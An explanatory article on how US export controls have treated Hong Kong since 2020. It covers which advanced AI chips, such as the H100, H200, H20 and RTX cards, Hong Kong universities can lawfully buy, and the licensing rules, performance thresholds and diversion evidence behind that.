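# US export controls on Hong Kong since 2020 and the computing power available to its universities

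## What does a reader need to know about export rules, AI chips and Hong Kong's universities?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI) through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Hong Kong is a special administrative region of China with its own customs and export controls, and until 2020 the EAR treated it as a separate destination, on easier terms than the mainland. BIS ended that arrangement in *Removal of Hong Kong as a Separate Destination* (2020), so every limit it has since placed on selling AI chips to China also applies to Hong Kong.

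Hong Kong's universities do research on AI, including AI safety, the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of that work requires owning the restricted chips or using someone else's. How much computing power the universities can get depends on US law, money and what foreign companies are willing to sell them.

### Which items the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines what the regulations cover. Everything physically in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is now. Exporters of these items have to check the rest of the rules to see whether they need a license.

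The harder case is a product made abroad, and it matters here because the leading AI chips are made abroad. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces most of them in Taiwan. Two tests bring foreign products under the EAR. One looks at content: for a destination such as China, a foreign-made product is usually covered if controlled US parts and software make up more than 25 percent of its value. The other looks at how the product came to be made, and it is the one that catches AI chips. Under this foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it meets the technical description of an advanced AI chip and if at least one of two things is true of its manufacture:

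- the chip is the direct product of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR; or
- it comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment, testing equipment included, is the direct product of such US technology or software.

Advanced chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, so in practice the second condition covers nearly every advanced AI chip, even if its designer has no other tie to the United States. In 2023 the rule applied only to chips bound for certain groups of countries, but it now applies to any destination. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach when it revised the chip rules in November 2026.

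Two of the exclusions from the EAR matter a good deal to universities. The first covers "published" software and technology, which anyone can get without restriction, such as by downloading them from a public website. This includes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. The second covers the results of fundamental research, provided that the researchers are free to publish them and intend to. Neither exclusion covers hardware, so a controlled chip remains controlled even when a laboratory uses it for open research.

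### From the control list to a license

An exporter whose item is subject to the EAR next checks the Commerce Control List, which sorts sensitive goods under short codes. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods, and the remaining digits identify the entry. Computers that contain such chips have a matching entry, 4A090. BIS created both entries in October 2022 and rewrote them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be sent to most places without a license.

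Whether a listed item needs a license depends on why it is controlled and where it is going. For most entries, the exporter looks up both in a table called the Commerce Country Chart. AI chips are controlled mainly for "regional stability", and the rules for that reason name the destinations directly, largely by country group. In BIS's lists of country groups, Group A contains mainly allies and export control partners, and Group D contains countries that raise some kind of concern. Country Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China and, since 2020, Hong Kong as part of China.

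BIS also requires a license to supply advanced chips to an organization headquartered in a D:5 country, even if the chips go somewhere else. A Hong Kong university that set up its own cluster in Tokyo would therefore seem to need the same permission as for one on its home campus.

Even when the rules require a license, an exporter can go without one if a license exception applies. An exception is a standing permission to export under stated conditions, so the exporter checks the conditions and does not have to wait for an individual decision. In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing for certain advanced chips. If no exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and the result depends heavily on the license review policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless there is a reason not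 to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to grant the license. For the same chips, the 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for D:5 countries and organizations headquartered in them, and a presumption of approval for most other destinations that needed a license.

The Entity List instead names particular companies, universities and institutes. BIS adds a foreign organization after judging that it threatens US national security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a license to send it the items its entry specifies, which can include goods that others in the same city could buy without one. Several mainland universities are on the list, including the Harbin Institute of Technology. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations,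 but it suspended that change within weeks. The suspension now runs until January 10, 2027, under *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

### Exports, reexports and transfers

The EAR distinguish three ways in which a chip can reach a new user.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A shipment or transmission out of the United States | A supplier in California sends a server to a Hong Kong university |
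| Reexport | A shipment from one foreign country to another | A dealer in Singapore sends the university a server from its stock |
| Transfer (in-country) | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A Hong Kong company sells the university its old server |

A server that only passes through Singapore on its way from California to Hong Kong counts as an export to Hong Kong. Because Hong Kong is part of China for these purposes, if a Shenzhen firm sells a server to a Hong Kong university, the sale would seem to be an in-country transfer, even though the server crosses a customs border.

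For years the distinction made little difference to a buyer in Hong Kong, because all three routes met the same presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which BIS issued in January, changed that. It moved exports from the United States to China to case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Reexports and in-country transfers stayed under the presumption of denial, as did what BIS calls "exports from abroad", such as a shipment straight from a factory in Taiwan. A university's chance of getting the same chip therefore depends on where it is shipped from. To get case-by-case review for Taiwanese-made chips, a supplier must first bring them to the United States, where an independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves.

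License requirements apply to transactions, not ownership. A university that lawfully bought GPUs before a rule change can keep using them, but giving them to another institution is a transfer, which is subject to the rules in force that day. Some equipment also needs software keys to unlock or renew its use. BIS treats these keys like the machine itself, so if hardware comes under a license requirement after delivery, later keys for it also need a license.

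Remote access, the use over a network of chips in a distant data center, moves no hardware to the user at all. BIS took up this case in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and did so by way of the data center. Anyone who sends chips to a data center now needs a license if they know that it will supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries. A data center that takes on such customers later has changed the end use of its chips, and that too can require a license. (Readers who consult this rule will find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where the earlier ones have "AI"; an executive order changed the term.)

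### How BIS measures a chip

To say which chips need a license, BIS needs a number for computing power. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to store each number. Most AI work doesn't require high precision, so it uses 16 bits or fewer, while scientific simulation often needs 64. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

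The formula multiplies by bit length because chips do shorter operations faster. The H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit rate, so a count of raw operations would make it seem twice as powerful at 8 bits. Multiplying by the bit length gives 15,832 at 8 bits, practically the same as at 16 bits. When the results for different bit lengths differ more, the highest one counts.

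Two conventions are easy to miss when calculating TPP from a manufacturer's data sheet. First, a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Second, the speed must be the "dense" one, which assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises a "sparse" speed, twice as high, for models in which half of the numbers are zero, arranged in a certain pattern so that the chip can skip them. Using the sparse figure for the H100 would give a TPP of more than 31,000.

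TPP leaves out a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, both of which matter in practice. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100, and so the same TPP, but it has much more memory and reads from it faster. The H800, which Nvidia made for China in 2023, matches the H100's AI computing speed but has slower links between chips, which is a handicap mainly when many chips work on one task. BIS has at times added other measures. The January 2026 rule, for example, limits both TPP and the speed at which a chip reads its memory.

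### What a safety lab does with GPUs

Nearly all of these chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Their makers first developed them to draw images, which requires doing the same simple calculation for millions of points at once. Running a language model requires similar work. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and the computer produces each piece of text by multiplying large tables of numbers together. The entries of the result do not depend on one another, so a GPU's thousands of small arithmetic units can calculate them at the same time. An ordinary processor has a few dozen cores, which are more versatile but do this work far more slowly. GPUs also have their own fast memory, which matters because the parameters have to move from memory to the arithmetic units repeatedly.

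A lab that studies the safety of language models does four things with such hardware:

- *Running a model* takes enough GPU memory to hold its parameters, which means a single GPU for a small model and one or more nodes for the largest open-weight ones (a node is one server in a cluster, usually with eight GPUs).
- *Fine-tuning a model*, which is to train a finished model further on new examples, takes several times as much memory as running it if all the parameters are to change, and only somewhat more if the lab trains a small set of added ones.
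- *Training a model from scratch* takes, for anything near the size of a commercial system, hundreds or thousands of GPUs with fast links between them for weeks or months.
- *Querying somebody else's model* takes no GPU of one's own, only an internet connection, money for the fees and a provider that accepts the customer.

The last of these is the only way to study a closed model, one that its maker offers solely as a service. The lab can see the model's answers but not its parameters or internal calculations, and it can change the model only as far as the provider allows. A lab that wants to know how a model arrives at a harmful answer generally has to run an open-weight model itself.

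### The universities

Hong Kong has eight publicly funded universities, which receive their grants through a government-appointed body, the University Grants Committee:

- the University of Hong Kong (HKU)
- the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK)
- the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST)
- the Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU)
- City University of Hong Kong (CityUHK)
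- Hong Kong Baptist University (HKBU)
- Lingnan University
- the Education University of Hong Kong (EdUHK)

At least four of them, HKU, CUHK, HKUST and HKBU, have researchers who publish on the safety of language models.

Several Hong Kong universities have sister institutions on the mainland with confusingly similar names, such as the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou). CityUHK has a counterpart in Dongguan, and HKBU runs a joint university in Zhuhai with Beijing Normal University. These are separate institutions under mainland law, with their own budgets and computers, so a cluster in Guangzhou does not belong to HKUST in Hong Kong. The same US chip limits apply to them, since all of China is in Country Group D:5. If one institution gave the other a server, the end user would change, which would count as a transfer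 under the EAR. Research papers often list both a Hong Kong university and a mainland one as affiliations, so the names alone do not show whose GPUs were used.

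## How did Hong Kong lose its separate treatment in 2020, and was the reason sound?

Hong Kong's separate place in US export rules came from the *United States-Hong Kong Policy Act of 1992*, which Congress passed five years before Britain returned the territory to China. Under section 201(a), US laws continued to apply to Hong Kong after July 1, 1997 in the same way as before. If an exporter could send a machine to British Hong Kong without a license, the handover alone did not create a license requirement, even if the same machine needed a license for Shanghai.

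Congress attached two conditions to this treatment. The first, in a passage on commerce, is that the United States should support Hong Kong's access to sensitive technologies for as long as it is satisfied that they are "protected from improper use or export". That passage expresses the "sense of Congress", a statement of policy without binding force. The binding condition, in section 202, is autonomy. If the president determines that Hong Kong is not autonomous enough to justify treating it differently from the rest of China under a particular law, he may suspend section 201(a) for that law. He may lift the suspension once he determines that Hong Kong has regained enough autonomy. A president who relies on section 202 therefore doesn't have to show that any controlled item was improperly used or exported.

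Congress was nonetheless worried before 2020 that goods might be diverted through Hong Kong. The *Hong Kong Human Rights and Democracy Act of 2019* required the Secretary of Commerce to report on violations of US export controls there and to identify, where possible, which items traders had reexported illegally, who received them and how the recipients used them.

### From certification to rule

On May 21, 2020, a spokesperson for China's legislature, the National People's Congress, announced that it would consider national security legislation for Hong Kong. Six days later, the US Secretary of State certified to Congress that Hong Kong no longer warranted the treatment it had received under US law before July 1997. The certification changed no export rule by itself, but on May 29 President Trump announced that his administration would begin to withdraw Hong Kong's separate treatment.

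BIS took the first step on June 30, the day China's new law took effect, by suspending all license exceptions that gave Hong Kong better terms than the mainland. It published the formal notice a month later. According to *US Export Controls and Hong Kong*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, goods already on their way could still arrive under the old terms. "Deemed exports" (releases of controlled technology to a foreign national rather than shipments abroad) that had relied on a suspended exception could continue until August 28.

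On July 14, Trump (2020) issued *Executive Order 13936*, which made the determination required by section 202 and suspended section 201(a) for a list of statutes. One was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS most of its authority. Trump gave agencies 15 days to start changing their regulations. He also declared a national emergency, which let him freeze the assets of people he held responsible for repression in Hong Kong.

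Two parts of the order affected universities directly. Trump told officials to take steps to end the Fulbright exchange program with China and Hong Kong, and to suspend cooperation in earth sciences between the US Geological Survey and an institute at CUHK.

BIS completed the change on December 23 with the rule that removed Hong Kong as a separate destination. It took no public comments beforehand, because the 2018 act exempts export rules from the requirement to do so. BIS estimated that the rule would add four hours of paperwork, at a cost of $120. Since BIS put the time for one application at 42.5 minutes, that amounts to only five or six more applications. The estimate leaves out sales that suppliers gave up without applying, but it suggests that BIS expected little immediate effect.

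### What the December rule changed

BIS deleted nearly every mention of Hong Kong, so that "China" now covers both, as the law firm Steptoe pointed out at the time. BIS could instead have added Hong Kong beside China in each list of restricted destinations.

| Part of the rules | Hong Kong before | Hong Kong after |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Country Chart | An entry of its own | China's entry |
| License exception for computers | Computer Tier 1 | Computer Tier 3 |
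| Country groups | A:6 and B | D:1, D:3, D:4 and D:5 |
| License exception for cooperating governments | Included | Excluded |
| License exception for reexports by trusted partners | Included | Excluded |
| Military end-use and end-user rules for China | Did not apply | Apply |

The computer tiers apply to a license exception for fast computers, whose terms are most generous for Tier 1 destinations and much narrower for Tier 3. Country groups similarly affect whether a destination can use many exceptions. Group B membership makes a number of them available, while the D groups rule out many, each for a different reason: national security (D:1), chemical and biological weapons (D:3), missile technology (D:4) and the US arms embargo (D:5).

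The military rules require a license for certain goods, including some otherwise uncontrolled microprocessors, if the supplier knows they are for a military user or use. A civilian university can still buy such goods without a license, but a careful supplier now has reason to ask what a laboratory does and who funds it.

The exception for reexports is the best example of what separate treatment meant in practice. Before 2020, a company in Hong Kong could send certain US-controlled goods on to other countries without asking BIS if Hong Kong's own government had authorized the shipment. In effect, BIS relied on Hong Kong's licensing officers to do part of its checking. That arrangement makes sense only if the officers decide independently of Beijing, and this condition is the strongest link between Hong Kong's autonomy and the risk of diversion (the movement of goods to a user or use the US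 has not authorized).

One change allows organizations in Hong Kong to apply, for the first time, to become "validated end users". BIS checks each applicant in advance and then lets it receive specified goods without a license for each shipment.

Some differences from the mainland remain because Hong Kong still runs its own customs and export control systems, but none gives a Hong Kong buyer easier access to controlled goods. A license application for a Hong Kong buyer does not need the Chinese government end-user statement that can be required for a mainland buyer, although BIS may ask for other documents. Exporters still report "HK" as the destination, so US trade statistics continue to show Hong Kong separately. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Clarification on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Mandatory Filing Requirements* (2020) confirmed this reporting practice within a week of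 the rule.

None of the changes banned an AI chip, either. The control list had no entry for advanced AI chips in 2020, and a civilian buyer in Hong Kong or Shanghai could order the best data-center GPUs on the market. In October 2022, BIS created such an entry and required a license for China. It did not have to mention Hong Kong. BIS confirmed in *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2023) that the new limits applied there, because Hong Kong has the same license requirements as China. The 2020 decision therefore began to affect the supply of AI chips to Hong Kong 22 months after BIS carried it out.

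### The emergency ended in 2026, but the export rules stayed

A national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents Biden and Trump renewed this one every year until Trump let it lapse in July 2026. The last renewal was the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Hong Kong* (2025).

The two governments described the result differently. China's Ministry of Commerce said on July 17 that Washington had confirmed the order "would be terminated", in line with commitments it had made at trade talks in Madrid. The State Department told AP that Trump had let the emergency end but that the order "otherwise remains in effect", including its finding that Hong Kong lacks autonomy. AP had first reported that the order was ending and later corrected its story.

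The laws behind these measures favor the State Department's reading. The asset freezes depended on the emergency, and they did change. Of the 48 people under sanctions, 9 came off the lists and 39 moved to a less restrictive one, where a separate act of Congress keeps them. But Trump suspended Hong Kong's separate treatment in export law under section 202 of the 1992 act, which requires a finding about autonomy but not an emergency, and BIS issued its rule under the Export Control Reform Act. To undo the change, a president would have to find that Hong Kong had regained sufficient autonomy, and BIS would then have to amend its regulations.

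Even so, the lapse left some uncertainty. Hong Kong Watch (2026), a campaign group that opposed the decision, warned that it could lead to the return of the old license exceptions. In August nine Democratic Members of Congress (2026) asked Trump which export control provisions still applied. BIS's conduct since then suggests that nothing has changed. Morrison Foerster's guide to the chip rule of November 2026 still defines China, for export control purposes, as including Hong Kong. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Washington Let Hong Kong's Emergency Order Expire*, unlike the State Department, treats the whole order as expired. But it too concludes that preferential treatment cannot return, because the 2026 US report on Hong Kong again found too little autonomy.

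### Would Hong Kong have escaped the chip rules otherwise?

Macau gives a good idea of what would have happened if BIS had not ended Hong Kong's separate treatment in 2020. Macau is China's other special administrative region and also has its own customs territory, but the United States never withdrew its separate status. The chip limits BIS introduced in October 2022 covered mainland China and Hong Kong but not Macau.

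BIS closed the gap about three months later, in January 2023, by extending the same limits to Macau, while stating that Macau remained a separate destination. BIS said it did this mainly because Macau is a special administrative region of China and goods sent there might be diverted to the mainland. It repeated this reasoning that October in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Its later chip rules, including the November 2026 rule on remote access, name Macau alongside Country Group D:5.

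Both facts also hold for Hong Kong, which handles far more trade than Macau. If BIS considered Macau's risk of diversion high enough to act, it is unlikely to have left Hong Kong out for long. Had Hong Kong kept its separate status in 2020, it would probably have had a few more months of unrestricted purchases in late 2022, then faced the same limits under a different heading. Macau's case also implies that a finding of renewed autonomy would not by itself restore Hong Kong's access to AI chips, because BIS needed no finding about autonomy to restrict them in Macau.

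The parallel with Macau has limits. For some of the controls, BIS also cited Chinese investment in a semiconductor development zone there, a reason specific to Macau. Hong Kong has far more American companies, which would have had more reason to lobby for softer terms, such as case-by-case review for civilian buyers. The comparison also covers only chips. For the many other goods that BIS controls, the 2020 rule made a difference that later rules might not have made.

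### The evidence on diversion

In the December 2020 rule, BIS argued that Hong Kong's lack of autonomy raised the risk of illegal diversion to the mainland, or to places such as Iran and North Korea. It added that the US government could no longer distinguish exports to Hong Kong from exports to the rest of China. BIS gave no figures or cases in support. The second claim also fits poorly with the rest of the rule, where BIS kept certain provisions because Hong Kong still had its own customs and export controls.

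There are nonetheless good reasons to take the risk seriously. Hong Kong is a major trading port for electronics. Nearly all of its exports are goods it first imported, and more than half go to the mainland. It is also easy to set up a company there. The government's stated policy is to enforce United Nations sanctions but not those imposed by individual countries, so BIS can expect little local help in stopping a shipment that breaks only US rules. A fully autonomous free port with the same sanctions policy could pose just as great a risk.

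Trade figures do not measure how much leaks. Chips pass through Hong Kong in enormous quantities, but most of this trade is lawful, and customs records do not identify a chip's final user. Enforcement actions provide more specific evidence. In June 2024 BIS put eight Hong Kong addresses on the Entity List because they were linked to shell companies that it suspected of sending sensitive goods to Russia. It had previously listed organizations, but it turned to addresses because people can replace a shell company faster than officials can list it. This is solid evidence that some Hong Kong traders evade US controls, although it concerns Russia and mostly ordinary electronics, not AI chips for the mainland.

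The known cases of AI chip diversion mainly involve places other than Hong Kong. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports on five prosecutions in which the US Justice Department describes relabeled goods and transit points in Southeast Asia. Hong Kong appears in some allegations. In a case made public in December 2025, prosecutors accused the owner of a New York technology company of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics firm, among others, to get Nvidia GPUs to China. The countries BIS named in November 2026 as having a higher than normal risk of diversion were Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

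This doesn't show that Hong Kong is safe. Since October 2022 a declared shipment of advanced chips to Hong Kong has needed the same license as one to Shenzhen, so a smuggler gains nothing by declaring Hong Kong as the destination. Smugglers look for places where the chips can arrive without a license, and until November 2026 those five countries were among them. The pattern is consistent with the rule on Hong Kong working, but also with Hong Kong never having been an important route. Only cases from before the rules could distinguish these explanations, and nobody had to smuggle GPUs then.

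### How Hong Kong and Beijing reply

The Chinese and Hong Kong governments dispute the political premise more than the claims about smuggling. Beijing says the national security law was necessary to restore stability after the mass protests of 2019, and it regards US measures over Hong Kong as interference in its affairs. Its foreign ministry's office in the city strongly rejected earlier renewals of the emergency, according to The Star's *US President Joe Biden renews Hong Kong's 'emergency status' in executive order* (2024). The Ministry of Commerce makes a broader complaint about chips. Its spokesperson accuses the United States of abusing export controls under the pretext of national security and disrupting the industry's supply chains, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

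Hong Kong and Beijing softened their tone when the emergency lapsed. The Hong Kong government noted a "positive shift" in US policy and asked Washington to resume and strengthen normal trade with the city (HKSAR Government, 2026). China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, made nearly the same request. Neither statement addresses diversion or offers measures that might reassure BIS about it, such as inspections of buyers or closer customs cooperation. Nor does either answer the charge of lost autonomy, beyond asking the United States to respect China's sovereignty and the rule of law in Hong Kong. The statements give officials concerned about where the chips end up little reason to change the rules.

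### Should universities pay for what traders do?

Even if there is a real risk that goods sent to Hong Kong will be passed on to someone else, the 2020 rule covers every buyer in the city. A university is among the buyers least likely to pass goods on, because it has a permanent address, public accounts and a machine room that inspectors can visit, and it publishes much of what it does with its equipment. Yet it needs the same license as a shell company that can order a server and disappear within days.

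BIS can use narrower tools, such as listing offenders, as it did with the eight addresses, or approving trustworthy buyers in advance as validated end users. It can also make exceptions to a whole-country requirement. In the five countries named in its November 2026 rule, BIS exempted chips destined for companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting. It has not made a similar exemption for universities in any of them. A university in Singapore now needs a license for advanced chips partly because of what traders there have done, so Hong Kong's universities are no longer the only ones with this complaint.

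There is, however, a serious answer to the objection, which concerns universities more than traders. Since 2022 US officials have restricted AI chip exports to China chiefly because of what organizations there might do with the chips, including military research. BIS has put several mainland universities on the Entity List, and Hong Kong's universities have sister campuses and many co-authors on the mainland. On this view, a chip that never leaves a Hong Kong campus can still be a concern if researchers across the border can use it or learn from the results. This argument justifies the limits on Hong Kong only if the controls on mainland universities are sound and Hong Kong's universities are close enough to the mainland ones to need the same treatment. The autonomy finding of 2020 does not establish the second point, since it concerned courts, policing and political rights, and BIS has never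 published an assessment of Hong Kong's universities.

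## Which AI chips can lawfully be sold to a Hong Kong university?

As of December 2026, a Hong Kong university can buy Nvidia's export-compliant workstation cards and some of its weaker data-center chips without a US license. The supplier needs a license for more powerful chips, up to about the level of the H200, and BIS will review the application case by case only if the chips ship from the United States. BIS presumes it will deny applications for the newer B200 and B300.

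The chips a Hong Kong university can buy have depended on limits BIS set for all of China in October 2022, October 2023, April 2025 and January 2026. The rules have no separate category for universities.

### October 2022: the A100 and H100

Under the first limit, a chip needed a license only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Nvidia's A100, its leading data-center chip since 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 GB/s. The newer H100 was far over the limit.

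BIS had stopped sales of both chips some weeks earlier, in August, with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without changing the regulations. The letter explicitly covered Hong Kong. BIS allowed Nvidia to keep handling orders for the two chips through its Hong Kong logistics center until September 2023, although the city's universities could not buy them.

The limit covered only chips that reached both its computing-speed and link-speed thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by slowing only the links. The A800 is an A100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 is an H100 with the same reduction. The slower links made little difference to a Hong Kong laboratory that used a few GPUs, and skilled engineers can work around them even in large training runs. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models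 largely on Nvidia chips, most of them H800s and H20s. The H800 stayed on the market for nearly seven months.

### October 2023: the A800 and H800

A year later BIS dropped link speed from the test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself, which stopped the A800 and H800. BIS also wanted to keep suppliers from selling several small chips in place of one large one, so it added a measure called performance density:

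performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters

A data-center chip now needs a license, or a license exception, if it meets any of these descriptions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2

Nvidia again designed chips to fit the limits. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 on about 814 square millimeters of silicon, a density of 2.9. That density would have been too high if the chip's TPP had been 2,400. The smaller L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and a density of about 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2.

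The test is looser for cards that the maker does not design or market for data centers, such as those for desktop workstations and games. The entry covers these only if their TPP is 4,800 or more, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 5880, a workstation card, has a TPP of about 4,400, so it is not covered. The RTX 4090, a gaming card popular with university laboratories, is covered because its TPP is about 5,300. A supplier can still send it to Hong Kong under the Notified Advanced Computing exception, but must notify BIS first and wait up to 25 days for an answer.

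### April 2025: the H20

The 2023 limits applied to how fast a chip calculates, but not to how fast it reads its memory. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a language model. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP but reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, against 3,350 for the H100. IFP estimated that the H20 runs models about 20 percent faster than the H100, which is almost exactly the ratio of their memory speeds. The H20 loses this advantage in training, which depends mostly on calculation speed. A safety laboratory that mainly runs finished models would have lost little by buying H20s instead of H100s.

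In April 2025 the US government sent Nvidia another letter, requiring a license to export the H20 to China, "including Hong Kong and Macau". The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The stated concern was that the chips might be used in Chinese supercomputers. Since 2022 BIS had required a license even for otherwise uncontrolled chips if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer above a certain size. IFP estimated that about 2,700 H20s in one data center would reach that size, and Chinese companies had some 1.3 million on order. The letter, as Nvidia described it to investors, had no exemption for small orders, so a university would need a license even for eight H20s.

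The US government eased its policy within months but kept the license requirement. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that licenses would be granted, and in August BIS began to issue them, after Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip, and few bought it.

### The chips and their status in December 2026

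The table assumes a civilian university that is not on any restricted list. "Case by case" applies only to exports from the United States. TPP figures are rounded and come from the makers' published speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Link speed (GB/s) | Status for a Hong Kong university |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L20 | 1,900 | 48 | 864 | 64 | No license |
| Nvidia RTX 5880 | 4,400 | 48 | 960 | 64 | No license |
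| Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 | under 4,800 | 84 | – | – | No license |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 5,300 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 | Notice to BIS, or a license |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | License, under the 2025 letter |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 600 | License, case by case |
| Nvidia A800 | 5,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 400 | License, case by case |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | License, case by case |
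| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | 400 | License, case by case on paper |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | License, case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 256 | 6,000 | 900 | License, case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 180 | 8,000 | 1,800 | License, presumption of denial |
| Nvidia B300 | over 50,000 | 288 | 8,000 | 1,800 | License, presumption of denial |

The RTX PRO 5500, the newest of the license-free cards, is among the strongest Nvidia chips still available to Chinese buyers, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Its TPP in the table is the maximum implied by its license-free status. *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, lists it with 84 GB of memory and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090. At about US$11,400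 each, eight cards would cost a laboratory about US$91,000, excluding the server.

The difficulty is supply. Customers in China have ordered more than six million of the cards, but Nvidia has indicated that it can make at most three million in 2027 for the whole world. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5 to 10 percent of what they asked for. A university ordering a few dozen is competing with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which together have ordered more than three million.

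BIS considers some Chinese chips subject to US export rules. In May 2025 it issued guidance that Huawei's Ascend 910 series had probably been made in breach of those rules, and that anyone who uses such chips without authorization risks breaking them too. Hong Kong does not enforce these rules, so the risk is mainly to universities that depend on American suppliers or funders. The 910C was also slower than the H100, with about 60 percent of its performance at running models, according to reports cited by IFP.

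### What the January 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) opened the case-by-case route on January 15, 2026, for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X is close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, while the H200 is well below both. Morrison Foerster's list of BIS's November 2026 changes does not include this review policy, so the policy appears still to apply.

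The easier review depends on a set of certifications. Without them, an application goes back to the presumption of denial.

| Condition | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|
| US supply | Sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them |
| Volume | China and Macau together receive no more than half of what US customers have received |
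| Use | No military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and no party on the Entity List |
| Customer screening | The recipient has procedures to keep barred users from reaching the chips over a network |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud users who are in, or have their headquarters in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela |
| Physical security | A description of how the recipient protects the equipment |
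| Testing | An independent US laboratory confirms the chips' specifications before they leave |

BIS measures the volume cap in TPP, separately for each product, counting from the day the product first went on sale in the United States. If US customers had received a million H200s by the date of an application, at most 500,000 could go to China and Macau. For a chip that Nvidia made specially for China, the cap is close to zero because hardly any were sold in the United States. The table therefore marks the H800 as "on paper", since only its specifications qualify. BIS also limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, which excludes new chips designed to fit under the limits.

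By the same reading of the rule, the older A100 and A800 chips are well below the limits and could get case-by-case review. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes them as banned from export to all Chinese entities. That may be close to the truth in practice, because a dealer with used A100s would have to tell BIS how many of the chips Nvidia had shipped to US customers, and probably only Nvidia knows.

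The conditions on cloud services could cause particular trouble for researchers who publish open-weight models. A recipient that provides computing infrastructure as a service must agree not to transfer model weights (the trained parameters) to any end user not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS authorizes it. Publishing an open-weight model gives the weights to everybody. A laboratory that keeps a server for its own members would seem not to be providing such a service, but a university that rents time on its cluster to companies or other universities might be. That university would need to settle the matter with BIS before publishing a model trained on the cluster.

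### How a university would buy eight H200s

A supplier needs a license to sell a Hong Kong university one server with eight H200s. The server qualifies for the easier review if the sale meets the other requirements.

The most important factor is where the server ships from. A server in California can get the easier review. A server in a Taiwanese factory, a Singapore warehouse or a Hong Kong company's machine room still faces the presumption of denial unless the supplier first brings it to the United States. Importing it would generally incur the 25 percent tariff that Trump put on the H200 and similar chips in January 2026, because the exemptions are mainly for chips that stay in the country.

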